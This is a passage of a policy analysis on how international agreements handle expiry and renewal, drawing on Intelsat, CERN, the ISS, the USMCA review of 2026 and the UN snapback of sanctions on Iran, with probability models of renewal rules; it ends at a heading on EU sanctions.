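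The facilities did not have to wait for their treaties to enter into force either. The XFEL's governments applied their convention provisionally from the day they signed it, 30 November 2009, but it entered into force definitively only on 1 December 2018, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Convention concerning the construction and operation of a European X-Ray Free-Electron Laser* (2020). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement concerning the Construction and Operation of a European Synchrotron Radiation Facility* gives 9 July 2004 as the date the ESRF convention entered into force for most of the original parties, more than fifteen years after they signed it and with only three and a half years of the first term remaining.

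This was possible partly because each facility is also a company. The ESRF is a company under French law and the XFEL is a German limited liability company. The governments choose the bodies that act as members or shareholders. Article 11 of the ESRF convention allowed governments to choose the company's members and appoint delegates to its council before the treaty entered into force. So the end of the treaty probably would not dissolve either company at once. But the company would still need money, and the governments would no longer have a treaty obligation to provide it.

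Both conventions are vague about the cost of leaving. The parties must agree on a departing member's share of dismantling costs and on compensation for losses before its withdrawal takes effect. It is unclear whether the remaining members could delay an exit by refusing to agree. The XFEL convention limits the possible bill by making Germany pay any dismantling costs above twice the facility's average annual operating budget.

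### CERN and the International Space Station

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has never had to renew its founding treaty because the treaty has no fixed term. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1971) has been in force since 1954. A member can withdraw by giving notice, which takes effect at the end of the following financial year.

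CERN's members decide which machines to build and how much to spend on them without reopening the question of how long the organisation should last. CERN closed one large collider, LEP, in 2000 and built the Large Hadron Collider in the same tunnel, under the same convention. Its council can change the financial rules in the same way. It adopted amendments to the Financial Protocol on 22 December 1970, and they took effect 26 days later.

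CERN's members can therefore disagree about the next machine without risking the laboratory's legal existence. But as with investment treaties that continue indefinitely, they have no set date when they must review the arrangement, so they have to raise the question themselves, either in budget talks or by threatening to leave.

The International Space Station also operates under an agreement with no expiry date, which the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and several European countries signed in 1998. Each partner's spending is subject to its own funding procedures, so each decides how long to keep operating its part. By April 2023, the United States, Japan, Canada and the European partners had committed to operating the station until 2030, but Russia only until 2028.

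Russia's part of the International Space Station provides much of the propulsion that keeps the station in orbit. If Russia stopped operating its part in 2028 and the other partners could not replace that propulsion, the station would have to close early, even though the agreement was still in force. When a project depends on each member's equipment, the shortest operating commitment can matter more than the term of the treaty.

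### Intelsat's interim agreement

The founders of Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites, postponed the decision on its permanent form. In the early 1960s the United States led in satellite technology and wanted a network quickly, partly to score a victory over the Soviet Union. It reached interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia in 1964. The terms favoured the United States, but to get them quickly it had to promise to renegotiate, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

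The United States began with about 60 percent of the votes on Intelsat's governing committee, and its share could not fall below half. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5 percentage points from other members. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if the committee had not agreed after 60 days. COMSAT, a private company set up under a 1962 American law, managed the network.

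Here too, members kept funding separate from how long the agreement lasted. They planned to contribute 200 million dollars in total. The committee could ask for more, but Article VI of the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) did not require any member to pay it. Members had to hold a special conference before the total could exceed 300 million dollars. They could therefore refuse to pay for a larger network without ending the existing one.

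The interim agreement set a timetable for its own replacement but no expiry date. Article IX required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States to call a conference within three months of the report. The members were to aim to have a new agreement in force by 1 January 1970. Article XV kept the interim agreement in effect until the permanent one replaced it.

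| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August 1964 | The interim agreement entered into force |
| December 1968 | The committee submitted its report |
| February and March 1969 | The first conference met |
| 1 January 1970 | The target date passed without an agreed text |
| February and March 1970 | A second conference met, and Japan and Australia proposed a compromise |
| April and May 1971 | The final conference agreed the text |
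| 20 August 1971 | The permanent agreement opened for signature |
| 12 February 1973 | The permanent agreement entered into force |

The members met both early deadlines and then missed the target by three years and six weeks. During that time, the committee kept approving budgets, contracts and launches under the 1964 voting rules. The network had reached every continent in 1969, so customers were already relying on it.

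Under Intelsat's interim agreement, the members' telecommunications bodies, not Intelsat, owned the satellites jointly, in proportion to what they had paid. If the agreement had expired on 1 January 1970, these co-owners would have had working satellites but no committee to set charges and no agreed manager. The permanent agreement made Intelsat the owner.

### Who gained from the delay

An interim agreement that lasts until its replacement takes effect lets the members renegotiate without risking a lapse. But it also favours any member that prefers the interim terms, which stay in force as long as the talks continue. At Intelsat, that member was the United States. The permanent agreement capped its share of the votes at 40 percent and, after a transition that lasted until 1979, ended COMSAT's management of the network. Because the members missed their target date for replacing the interim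 agreement, the United States kept its voting majority for another three years.

The United States could also have kept the new agreement from taking effect. Two-thirds of the members had to approve it, and they had to hold at least two-thirds of the quotas that determined voting power, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). The American quota was more than half of the total, so the other members could not reach the quota threshold without the United States.

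There is little sign that the United States deliberately stalled. *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers* includes an American contribution on the permanent arrangements dated October 1967, more than a year before the committee's report was due. The United States also called the first conference on time. Merging the proposals into one text and getting dozens of governments to approve it could easily have taken until 1973, even if everyone had worked quickly.

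It is harder to explain why the United States accepted a weaker position at all. Article IX gave the others a promise of talks and a say in general policy, but it also required the committee to consider making the interim arrangements permanent. The American government seems to have wanted goodwill as much as control. If it had cared only about its votes, it might have waited much longer to accept a weaker position. Forethought notes that imposing a system would have undermined the American aim of winning over other countries, which also had to build ground stations or let American companies build them.

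The two-thirds threshold helped to limit the delay. The Netherlands, Italy and West Germany completed ratification between May and July 1973, after the new agreement had entered into force. If every member had needed to ratify first, the interim agreement would have continued until at least July. West Germany and Turkey had begun applying the new agreement provisionally on 24 January 1973, nineteen days before it took effect, presumably to avoid dropping out when the old one ended.

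The other members might have done even worse with a fixed expiry date. The United States had the technology and money to build a satellite system alone. European governments had considered threatening to set up a rival, but concluded that they lacked the technology. They could have left the interim agreement on three months' notice, but they had no better alternative. If the agreement had expired in 1970, they would have had to negotiate a new one while facing the loss of the network, and the United States could have demanded more for keeping it open.

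## How the default, the voting threshold and the number of members affect survival

Intelsat's permanent agreement could take effect once two-thirds of the members, holding enough of the votes, had approved it. ITER will need all seven members to agree on an extension. In organisations of this size, the number of members that must agree can matter as much as what happens when nobody acts. A small probability model helps separate the two effects.

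### One deadline, nine members

Suppose an agreement has n members and its term is about to end. Each member approves continuation with probability a, objects with probability q, or takes no valid step with probability s, where a + q + s = 1. A member that takes no valid step may have forgotten the date, sent its letter late or failed to get a bill through parliament in time. To begin with, all members have the same probabilities and choose independently.

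Suppose each of n members independently approves of renewal with probability a and stays silent with probability s. If renewal needs a unanimous decision, every member has to approve, so the chance that the agreement survives is aⁿ. If the agreement renews automatically unless a member gives notice, silence has the same effect as approval, and the chance of survival is (a + s)ⁿ. The formulas differ only by s, so the default affects survival only through members that stay silent.

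This example has nine members, with a = 0.90, q = 0.02 and s = 0.08. These values are illustrative, not estimates for a real organisation. The table adds a third rule, a vote that passes with at least six approvals out of nine. The chance that it passes is the sum of C(9, k) × aᵏ × (1 − a)⁹⁻ᵏ for k from 6 to 9, where C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of nine.

| Rule | Survives one deadline | Survives four in a row |
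|---|---|---|
| Unanimous decision | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Automatic renewal that any one notice can end | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Decision by six of nine | 0.99 | 0.97 |

All nine members are fairly keen to continue, but a decision that requires unanimity still fails 61 percent of the time. In nearly three-quarters of those failures, no member has objected. Each member would have to approve with probability 0.988 for a unanimous vote to succeed 90 percent of the time, and with probability 0.997 for four such votes in a row to have the same chance of all succeeding.

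An agreement with five-year terms needs four renewals to last 25 years. With terms of twelve and a half years, it would need only one, and its chance of lasting that long under unanimity would be 0.39 instead of 0.02. Longer terms help because they require fewer renewal votes, provided that members are at least as willing to approve a longer term as a shorter one.

Average lifetimes differ in the same way. An agreement that survives each deadline with probability r lasts 1/(1 − r) terms on average, counting the first. With five-year terms, that is about 8 years under unanimity, 30 years under automatic renewal and 600 years under the six-of-nine vote. The last figure is unrealistic because no government's attitude stays the same for centuries, but it shows how rarely four of nine fairly willing members would fail to approve at the same deadline.

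### More members and a lower threshold

With the same probabilities for each member, the number of members changes the results considerably.

| Members | Unanimous decision | Automatic renewal that any one notice can end | Decision by two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 15 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.998 |

Under the first two rules, each extra member is another government that could end the agreement. Under the two-thirds rule, extra members make renewal more likely, because each member approves with a probability well above two-thirds, and the share that approves tends to be closer to that probability in a larger group. If each member approved only half the time, a larger group would be less likely to reach two-thirds.

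These comparisons change both the default and the number of members needed to stop the agreement. When a single notice can end automatic renewal, every member has a veto, which no member has under a six-of-nine vote. The equivalent of the six-of-nine vote is automatic renewal that ends only if four members object, since either way it takes four members to stop the agreement.

| Default | One member can stop it | Four members must act or fail to act to stop it |
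|---|---|---|
| The agreement ends unless members approve | 0.39 | 0.992 |
| The agreement continues unless members object | 0.83 | 0.99998 |

If renewal requires a unanimous decision, changing the default to automatic renewal raises the chance of survival by about 45 percentage points, and lowering the voting threshold raises it by about 60. Once the threshold is lower, changing the default as well adds less than one point. The threshold can therefore matter more than the default, and the parties to the NPT benefited from a low threshold in 1995.

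Which rule is safer depends on how often members fail to act. If q stays at 0.02 but s rises to 0.23, the six-of-nine vote and automatic renewal with a single veto both give about a 0.83 chance of renewal. If members are silent more often than that, automatic renewal is safer, because the vote too often falls short of six approvals.

A majority rule gives much less protection if members have unequal votes and one has enough to block the decision alone, as the United States had when Intelsat's members approved their permanent agreement. If one of the nine members has such a veto, renewal needs the support of that member and at least five of the other eight. The agreement's chance of surviving one deadline then falls from 0.99 to 0.90, and its chance of surviving four falls from 0.97 to 0.64.

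### When members influence each other

Governments' choices are correlated, because a financial crisis can delay all their budgets at once and allies often follow each other. Suppose all nine take the same position with probability c and otherwise choose independently, as before.

| Probability c that all nine move together | Unanimous decision | Automatic renewal that any one notice can end | Decision by six of nine |
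|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

If the members always move together, they behave like a single government, so the voting threshold makes no difference and only the default matters. The six-of-nine vote is no longer better than automatic renewal once c passes about two-thirds. A low threshold therefore protects well against one uncooperative member but poorly against a crisis that distracts everyone.

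Members' positions can also persist from one deadline to the next. The US-China science agreement missed at least three end dates between 2017 and 2024, which looks more like a lasting disagreement than a series of unrelated delays. The figures for four renewals treat the deadlines as independent, so they are probably too pessimistic for agreements whose members have already renewed once. If positions persist, the chance of four unanimous renewals is between 0.02 and 0.39.

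If a notice removes only the member that gives it, as at the European XFEL, the agreement will almost always survive, so it is more useful to ask how many members remain. With q = 0.02, the chance that at least eight of the nine members stay at a given deadline is 0.99, and an average of 8.3 remain after four deadlines. If each renewal kept only the members that approved it, members that did not respond would also leave, and an average of only 5.9 would remain after four deadlines.

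That average can hide the loss of a member the others cannot replace, such as Russia, which provides propulsion for the International Space Station. If three of the nine members are essential, the chance that all three remain is 0.94 after one deadline and 0.78 after four. Departures can also encourage further departures by raising costs for those who stay. If nine members share the costs equally and three leave, each of the other six pays 50 percent more.

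The figures so far assume that members stay silent by accident, but a member can also do so to gain leverage. Under unanimity, a government that wants the agreement to continue can delay its approval to get something in return. Simsek and Yildiz (2014) call the delay of agreements until the last minute one of the most robust regularities in bargaining, and show that it can result from optimism about future bargaining power, such as before an election. Suppose that one in twenty of the members that would otherwise approve hold out too long. The chance of renewal falls from 0.39 to 0.24 under unanimity, but only from 0.99 to 0.97 under a six-of-nine vote, where a government also gains little by holding out because the others can proceed without it. Under automatic renewal the chance stays at 0.83, since silence doesn't block renewal. But a government can still bargain by giving notice, as South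 Korea did in 2019, and if this doubled q to 0.04, the chance would fall to 0.69.

### The cost of a wrong default

A high chance of survival is an advantage only if the agreement is worth keeping. Let p be the probability that continuing would be the wrong outcome, C the harm from wrongly continuing, and E the harm from wrongly letting the agreement lapse. The expected harm from error is p × C if the agreement continues by default and (1 − p) × E if it lapses by default. Continuation is the better default when its expected harm is lower, which is the case when p is below E/(E + C).

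Suppose that closing a shared research facility by mistake would cause a loss of 10, because its staff would leave and experiments would stop halfway. Keeping it open by mistake would cause a loss of 2. Continuation is then the better default as long as p, the probability that closing is the right choice, is below 10/12, or about 0.83. With p = 0.30, the expected loss is 0.6 if the facility continues by default and 7.0 if it closes.

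For an agreement to share sensitive military technology, the losses might be the other way round. A mistaken lapse could cause a loss of 1, because the parties can sign again in a few months, but continuing with a partner that has become hostile could cause a loss of 19. The limit is then 1/20, or 0.05. With p = 0.10, the expected loss is 1.9 from continuing and 0.9 from lapsing. Lapse is therefore the better default, even though continuing would be right nine times out of ten.

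The exit clause affects C, because a mistake wastes more the longer it takes to undo. If the research facility wastes 2 each year and a member can stop it in one year, C is 2. If stopping it takes eight years, C is 16, and the limit drops from 0.83 to 10/26, or 0.38.

Choosing the right value for p is harder because the default takes effect only when the members have failed to decide, and that failure is itself evidence that something is wrong. Suppose that continuing would be wrong in 10 percent of all cases, and that members deadlock in 60 percent of those cases but in only 10 percent of the others. Then 6 percent of all cases are deadlocks where continuing is wrong, and 9 percent are deadlocks where it is right. Among deadlocks, p is therefore 6/15, or 40 percent, which is four times the rate across all cases.

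If leaving the research facility takes one year, continuation is still clearly the better default. If leaving takes eight years, lapse becomes slightly better, although continuation would have seemed right before the deadlock. Negotiators who choose a default based on an agreement's general record may therefore be too optimistic about the cases in which that default will apply.

The formula also assumes that all members face the same costs. But the country that hosts a facility loses jobs when it closes, while another member may save money. C includes harm to people outside the membership only if somebody adds it. Two governments can therefore agree on every probability and still want different defaults.

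### What studies of duration have found

Most research on fixed terms is about why states choose them, not how many agreements survive them. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, treats a finite duration as insurance against events outside governments' control that can later change who benefits from an agreement. A government that expects such changes might refuse to sign, but an end date makes signing less risky.

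Her formal model predicts that states will use finite durations more often when they face more uncertainty and are more risk-averse, and less often when the cost is higher, presumably because they have to negotiate again when an agreement expires. She tested these predictions on a random sample of agreements and found strong support for them.

Uncertainty is difficult to measure. In a 2009 working paper on the data, Koremenos describes how researchers inferred the problem behind each agreement from its goals and from background reading. For example, they classed a 1973 investment agreement between France and Mauritius as one with an uncertain future because Mauritius depended on sugar and had ethnic divisions and a rapidly growing population. Other people coded the clauses, so that a fixed term would not influence the judgement about uncertainty. At least two coders worked on each agreement,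 and they disagreed on about 4 percent of the quantitative questions.

In that version of the data, 80 percent of economic agreements faced uncertainty about future conditions, compared with 48 percent of environmental ones. This fits the higher share of fixed terms among economic agreements, but comparing two subjects is weak evidence by itself. Her 2005 test is stronger because it includes several causes at once. It supports the idea that states have reasons for choosing a fixed term, but it doesn't show which default should apply when the term ends.

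Earlier agreements between the same governments may also affect the choice. In *Design in Context*, Copelovitch and Putnam (2014) argue that theories like Koremenos's leave out this history. If states design agreements deliberately, terms that worked before should influence what they write next. Copelovitch and Putnam tested how existing and prior agreements affect limits on duration, exit clauses and provisions for settling disputes.

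Past cooperation could explain both the choice of automatic renewal and the renewals themselves, which is another reason to be careful when comparing survival rates among the American nuclear agreements. A fair test would compare pairs of governments with similar histories but different renewal clauses.

A fixed term also seems to make the first negotiation faster. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) examined a random sample of agreements from different fields. Agreements without a finite duration took twice as long to negotiate as finite or otherwise short-term ones. The difference may partly reflect the subject matter, since governments may make their most difficult commitments permanent.

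The explanation they tested comes from Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation* (1998). In his model, states first bargain over the terms and then decide repeatedly whether to keep to them. States that expect to deal with each other for a long time have more reason to keep their promises, because they would lose future cooperation by cheating. But they also have more reason to hold out for a better deal at the start, because they will have to live with the terms for longer.

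Renewal talks may use up the time that a fixed term saves in the first negotiation. If a fixed term cuts that negotiation from two years to one, and each renewal takes three months of talks, four renewals use up the year saved. Automatic renewal avoids those talks, but by Fearon's reasoning it could also slow the first negotiation, because an agreement that usually rolls over has a long expected life. The comparison that Bearce and colleagues report does not separate agreements that roll over from those that lapse.

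### Evidence on defaults

The closest evidence on how governments respond to defaults comes from optional treaty commitments. Galbraith (2013), in *Treaty Options*, studied reservations and similar mechanisms, which let a state vary how much of a treaty it accepts. A treaty can offer the same commitment as an opt-in, which binds a state only if it declares that it accepts, or as an opt-out, which binds it unless it declines. A government that weighed only costs and benefits should usually end up with the same commitment either way.

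Galbraith found that the way a treaty frames a choice strongly affects what states choose, and that the effects fit behavioural economics better than rational choice. *Playing the Negotiated Choice Architecture Game* (Broude, 2015) reports that her quantitative comparison of human rights treaties showed significantly different effects for opt-in and opt-out provisions. For example, *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations*, published by Climate Home News, reports that only a small percentage of states accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, when a treaty required them to opt in.

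This makes it more plausible that s is large enough to matter. But it is easy to postpone accepting a court's jurisdiction over disputes that may never happen. Governments that pay for a laboratory consider its funding in every budget, so they are less likely to overlook its renewal. An opt-in declaration can also require real work domestically, so its rarity may not be a psychological effect. The cause doesn't change the survival formulas, but it does affect the remedy, because a reminder can help a government that has forgotten a deadline but not one whose parliament is too slow.

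Most research on defaults concerns individuals. People tend to stay with whatever happens if they do nothing, which psychologists call status quo bias. *Behavioral International Law and Economics*, from the European Society of International Law (ESIL), concludes that this bias makes legal defaults crucial. Van Aaken's 2014 article of the same title, in the Harvard International Law Journal, is more cautious about applying findings on individuals to states. Economic models of international law have usually treated the state as a single rational actor, assuming that individual biases cancel out or don't occur in collective bodies. She doubts that assumption, but acknowledges that applying psychology to states raises difficulties of its own.

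A default could have a weaker or stronger effect on a government than on an individual. A foreign ministry has lawyers and calendars, so it is less likely to forget a deadline. But it also has to get the finance ministry, the cabinet and sometimes parliament to act, any of which can cause delay. Van Aaken cites experiments by Emilie Hafner-Burton and colleagues that used students to study preferences about international cooperation and then confirmed the results with a smaller group of real decision-makers. A similar experiment on renewal could test how officials respond to a default, but it would not measure the delays between institutions.

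### What remains unmeasured

None of these studies measures how often agreements survive their renewal deadlines under each rule. Koremenos counts an agreement only once even if the parties extend it, by default or otherwise. Bearce and colleagues measure the time before the first signature, and Galbraith studies optional commitments within treaties. They all support parts of the model, but none gives values for a, q and s.

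Data on actual agreements set only rough limits on the chance that a party gives notice. Governments ended four of more than 2,600 investment agreements in 2023. If every agreement had two parties and each termination came from one party's notice, a given party had about a 0.08 percent chance of giving notice that year, or 0.4 percent over five years at the same rate. The 2 percent in the example is five times as high. But a government saves very little by ending a little-used investment treaty, while it saves a yearly contribution by leaving a laboratory.

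The American nuclear agreements give an even less precise estimate. Those with automatic renewal have reached at least five deadlines since 2018, and all survived. Even if the chance of survival at each deadline were only 55 percent, five survivals in five deadlines would happen about one time in twenty.

A better study could begin with the data from Koremenos's 2016 book, published by chapter in *Data Files*. Her coding covers duration, extension and termination, so researchers could follow each agreement to its deadlines and record what happened. They would still find it hard to separate approval from inaction. Under automatic renewal, a government that values an agreement and one that has forgotten it both stay silent, and under renewal by decision, a government can refuse by never answering. Researchers would need internal records to show whether silence was deliberate, like those that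 show how Japan and the United States decided to stay silent in 1970.

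## Clauses that combine the two rules

Drafters can combine the two rules, for example by scheduling the renewal decision years before the agreement expires, or by having members vote on whether to end the agreement rather than whether to renew it. Intelsat's interim agreement combined them by staying in force until its replacement took effect. The designs below differ mainly in what happens if the members deadlock.

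| Design | Example | If the members deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date with an early review | US-Mexico-Canada Agreement | The agreement continues with yearly reviews, then ends in 2036 |
| Reversed vote after a complaint | UN sanctions relief for Iran, 2015 to 2025 | The relief ends after 30 days |
| Unanimous renewal every six months | EU economic sanctions on Russia | The sanctions end at the next deadline |
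| Open-ended measure adopted by majority | EU hold on Russian central bank assets, since December 2025 | The assets stay where they are |

### A sixteen-year term with a review in year six

On 1 July 2020, the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which had no end date. During the negotiations, the first Trump administration proposed a five-year "sunset clause". Canada and Mexico objected that it would create uncertainty for investors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026). The three governments agreed on a sixteen-year term, with a review after six years. No earlier US free trade agreement had a clause like this.

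Article 34.7, printed in the International Trade Administration's *Final Provisions* (2023), ends the agreement on 1 July 2036 unless all three parties confirm that they want a new sixteen-year term. Their first chance to confirm was at a joint review on the sixth anniversary, 1 July 2026. Each head of government must confirm in writing. If all three do, the agreement gets another sixteen years and the next review follows within six years. If any does not, the parties must hold a review every year for the rest of the term. The three leaders can still extend the agreement at any time before it expires.

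A deadlock in year six therefore has no immediate effect on trade. The agreement continues for ten more years, as it would under automatic renewal, and then ends unless all three parties have agreed to extend it.

Article 34.7 doesn't specify when the new sixteen years begin. Commentators usually count from the confirmation, so three confirmations in July 2026 would have moved the expiry date to 2042. But the clause refers to extending the existing term by sixteen years, which could mean 2052. If the sixteen years run from the confirmation, governments that confirmed at every six-year review would always have at least ten years left. Without a confirmation, the expiry date stays the same.

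Any party can also withdraw under Article 34.6 on six months' notice, which leaves the agreement in force for the other two, whereas expiry ends it for all three. If the United States withdrew, Canada and Mexico would keep the agreement with each other, but if the United States stayed and kept refusing to confirm, they would lose the agreement in 2036. Canada and Mexico also belong to the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, which would limit the damage between them.

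### The United States declines in July 2026

The three governments met online on 1 July 2026. Canada and Mexico supported extending the USMCA for another sixteen years. President Claudia Sheinbaum of Mexico had announced the day before that she had signed a letter asking for the extension, according to Blanco's *What 'Not Renewed' Means* (2026). The United States "did not agree to renew the USMCA in its current form", US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (USTR, 2026). He told an interviewer that the administration was not prepared to "rubber stamp" the agreement, according to *US Decides Against Renewing USMCA, Shifting to Rolling Talks* (Claims Journal, 2026).

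Greer's statement also said that the USMCA "is not renewed", but the agreement had not expired, as the law firm White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026) explained to clients. Companies kept their tariff preferences and investment protections, and the rules of origin, which determine which goods qualify for those preferences, did not change. Governments could still bring disputes.

The refusal triggered the yearly reviews and new duties under US law, which requires Greer's office to brief Congress within 20 days of a review and to report at least 70 days before each annual review. The agreement does not set a format or timetable for these reviews, and by late September the parties had not announced either.

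Greer's office began preparing for the next review on 5 October, when it published a notice inviting comments until 12 January 2027 (Neuffer 2026, *USTR initiates next stage of USMCA review*). American law requires such a notice at least 270 days before a joint review. If that also applies to annual reviews, the next one cannot take place before 2 July 2027.

Article 34.7 makes it much easier to extend the existing text than to change it. An extension needs only three letters from heads of government. A revised agreement has to go through each country's procedures for amendments, which in the United States may include a vote in Congress. Blanco notes that the law giving trade agreements an expedited vote expired in 2021. The American government wants revisions, so the simpler procedure is of little use to it.

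### Talks and tariffs since July

The United States has been negotiating with Mexico and Canada separately. Greer met Sheinbaum in Mexico City on 23 July, during a third round of talks that covered cars, steel, agriculture and labour, according to USTR's *Joint Statement from Ambassador Jamieson Greer and Mexican Secretary of Economy* (2026).

On 27 November, Sheinbaum said that about 90 American complaints about non-tariff barriers had been resolved, though the wider talks remained open (The Rio Times' *Mexico Says 90 US Trade Disputes Are Settled* (2026)). The same day, she said she hoped for a deal in December to reduce American tariffs on Mexican cars, steel and aluminium (Guzmán's *Sheinbaum confía en tener ya renegociado el TMEC para diciembre* (2026)). A tariff deal would not by itself extend the USMCA. On 28 November, traders on Polymarket, a prediction market, put the chance of an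 extension in 2026 at about 5 percent.

Talks with Canada broke down around 21 August, and the next day the United States began charging an extra 50 percent tariff on a list of Canadian goods that includes wine, cement and hockey sticks. The Rio Times' *US-Canada Tariff Talks Face a 50% Deadline* (2026) reports that goods that meet the USMCA's rules are not exempt, and that President Trump has threatened a 50 percent tariff on Canadian cars and steel from 1 January 2027.

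Prime Minister Mark Carney met Trump for just under twenty minutes on 18 November, at a summit in China. *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact* (Percival, 2026) quotes him as describing the talks as "two steps forward, one step back". Canada and the United States still had no deal by 2 December.

### Useful warning or prolonged pressure?

The case for an early review is based largely on experience with NAFTA. NAFTA had no scheduled review, so a government that wanted changes had little choice but to threaten to leave. Brookings' *When dispute settlement falters* (2026) attributes this argument to C. J. Mahoney, a former deputy US trade representative, who expected a predictable cycle of reviews to make updates routine. Brookings' *USMCA review reviewed* (2026) adds a political reason. NAFTA largely dropped off Congress's agenda after it was approved, and by 2016 both main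 presidential candidates wanted to renegotiate it.

An agreement can schedule reviews without setting an expiry date. *USMCA Review and Extension Predictions* (2026), a post on a trade law blog, welcomes scheduled reviews but calls the expiry clause unnecessary and likely to cause chaos. An American trade official took the opposite view in 2017, telling Congress that it takes "a fair amount of political pressure" to bring countries together to work on an agreement. Governments could have updated their old investment treaties at any time and mostly did not, which gives the official's view some support.

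The pressure falls mainly on Canada and Mexico, which depend so heavily on the American market that they cannot credibly threaten to leave, whereas the United States can. Dominic LeBlanc, Canada's minister for trade with the United States, suggested in February 2026 that uncertainty might be one partner's objective (Associated Press' *Canada Warns USMCA Could Face Annual Reviews*). In the Inter-American Dialogue's *What Will Annual Reviews Mean for the USMCA?*, Valeria Moy, who heads a Mexican research institute, called the yearly negotiations a "pressure lever". Greer had said in December 2025 that the clause existed so that a party could leave, revise or renegotiate the agreement.

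Johnson (2020), writing for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, foresaw that the review could become a routine way to keep the agreement up to date or lead to another "shotgun style renegotiation". The first review was closer to the latter. Brookings' account argues that digital trade, critical minerals and other possible updates got less attention than tariffs, migration and fentanyl. It still calls the review a procedural success because the governments met and followed the required steps, which is a fairly low bar for a process meant to update an agreement.

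The refusal gave companies ten years' warning that the USMCA might end, but little indication of whether the United States intends to let the agreement lapse or just wants better terms. William Reinsch, a veteran trade analyst, expects most companies to put their plans on hold in the meantime, including American ones that export to Canada or Mexico (CSIS's *The Next Phase of USMCA*). Cecily Fasanella, a consultant who also contributed to the Inter-American Dialogue's discussion, expects hesitation but little relocation of existing investment. Both made their forecasts in the first weeks after the decision. The refusal's effect on investment will be hard to measure because tariffs were changing at the same time.

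The distant expiry date has also given the United States little reason to hurry. *Trump Administration Decides Not To Extend USMCA for Another Term* (2026) argues that because the agreement lasts until 2036, the administration may not face enough economic harm to make it confirm an extension. The decision could pass to a later president, since the United States will hold presidential elections in 2028 and 2032, before the agreement expires.

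The renewal clause is responsible for less than critics sometimes claim. The United States could have imposed the August tariffs on Canada whether or not the USMCA had an end date, and NAFTA also allowed it to withdraw on six months' notice. Article 34.7 adds a way to bargain that is less risky than giving notice of withdrawal. A government that wants concessions can withhold its renewal letter every year while keeping the benefits of the agreement.

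The Brookings chapter on dispute settlement proposes reversing the default, so that the agreement would renew automatically unless all three governments agreed to end it. Canada alone could then prevent the agreement from expiring. This would remove the leverage of withholding a letter, but it would reassure investors less than the chapter suggests, since the United States could still withdraw on six months' notice.

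### The reversed vote on Iran

The UN Security Council adopted nearly the opposite design for Iran in 2015. Under its Resolution 2231, Iran could lose its relief from UN sanctions within thirty days of a complaint, whereas existing benefits under the USMCA continue for years after a disagreement.

The resolution endorsed a deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for the lifting of sanctions. Western governments wanted a way to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal. Under the Council's ordinary rules, new sanctions need nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto them. Russia or China could therefore have blocked an attempt to restore the sanctions on Iran.

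Paragraphs 11 and 12 avoided this by having the Council vote on keeping the sanctions lifted instead of on restoring them. Any state that took part in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had thirty days to vote on a draft resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed a draft within ten days, the Council's president had to propose one. If the draft failed or the Council never voted, the old sanctions came back.

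A veto could only block the draft that protected Iran, so it could restore the sanctions but not prevent them. This is why diplomats called the mechanism "snapback". Britain or France could therefore restore the sanctions alone, by complaining and then vetoing the draft.

If no state used snapback by 18 October 2025, it would expire along with Resolution 2231, and the sanctions would stay lifted permanently. The default therefore favoured Iran for the ten years, unless a complaint reversed it.

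The United States tried to use the mechanism in August 2020, two years after it left the deal, arguing that the resolution still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the fifteen Council members objected, and the Council's president declined to act on the complaint. The United States declared the sanctions restored anyway, but few other governments applied them. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in 2021.

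Britain, France and Germany had a stronger case when they complained on 28 August 2025. They were still in the deal, and Iran had enriched uranium to 60 percent, above the deal's limit of 3.67 percent. They offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran restored access for UN nuclear inspectors, dealt with its stock of enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The two sides did not reach an agreement.

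On 19 September the Council voted on a draft to keep the sanctions lifted. Four members supported it (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine opposed it and two abstained. A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the resolution by six months, which would have postponed the decision until April 2026. Their proposal failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September.

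The reversed vote very likely changed the outcome. Under the ordinary rule, the nine opponents of relief might have had enough votes to pass new sanctions, but Russia and China would almost certainly have vetoed them.

It did not settle whether the complaint was valid. Iran, Russia and China argued that the three European governments had no right to complain because they had broken their own commitments under the deal and had not completed its dispute-resolution procedure. The Europeans replied that they had begun that procedure in January 2020 and that Iran's breaches were plain. On 18 October 2025 Iran, Russia and China told the UN that Resolution 2231 had ended on schedule. The EU had already reimposed its own sanctions on 29 September.

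As a result, some governments treat the UN sanctions as binding, while Russia and China regard them as void. The resolution specified, down to the hour, what would follow a complaint, but it did not assign anyone to rule on a disputed one. A similar gap left the intelligence pact between Japan and South Korea in doubt for three years, although the stakes were much lower.

### EU sanctions on Russia

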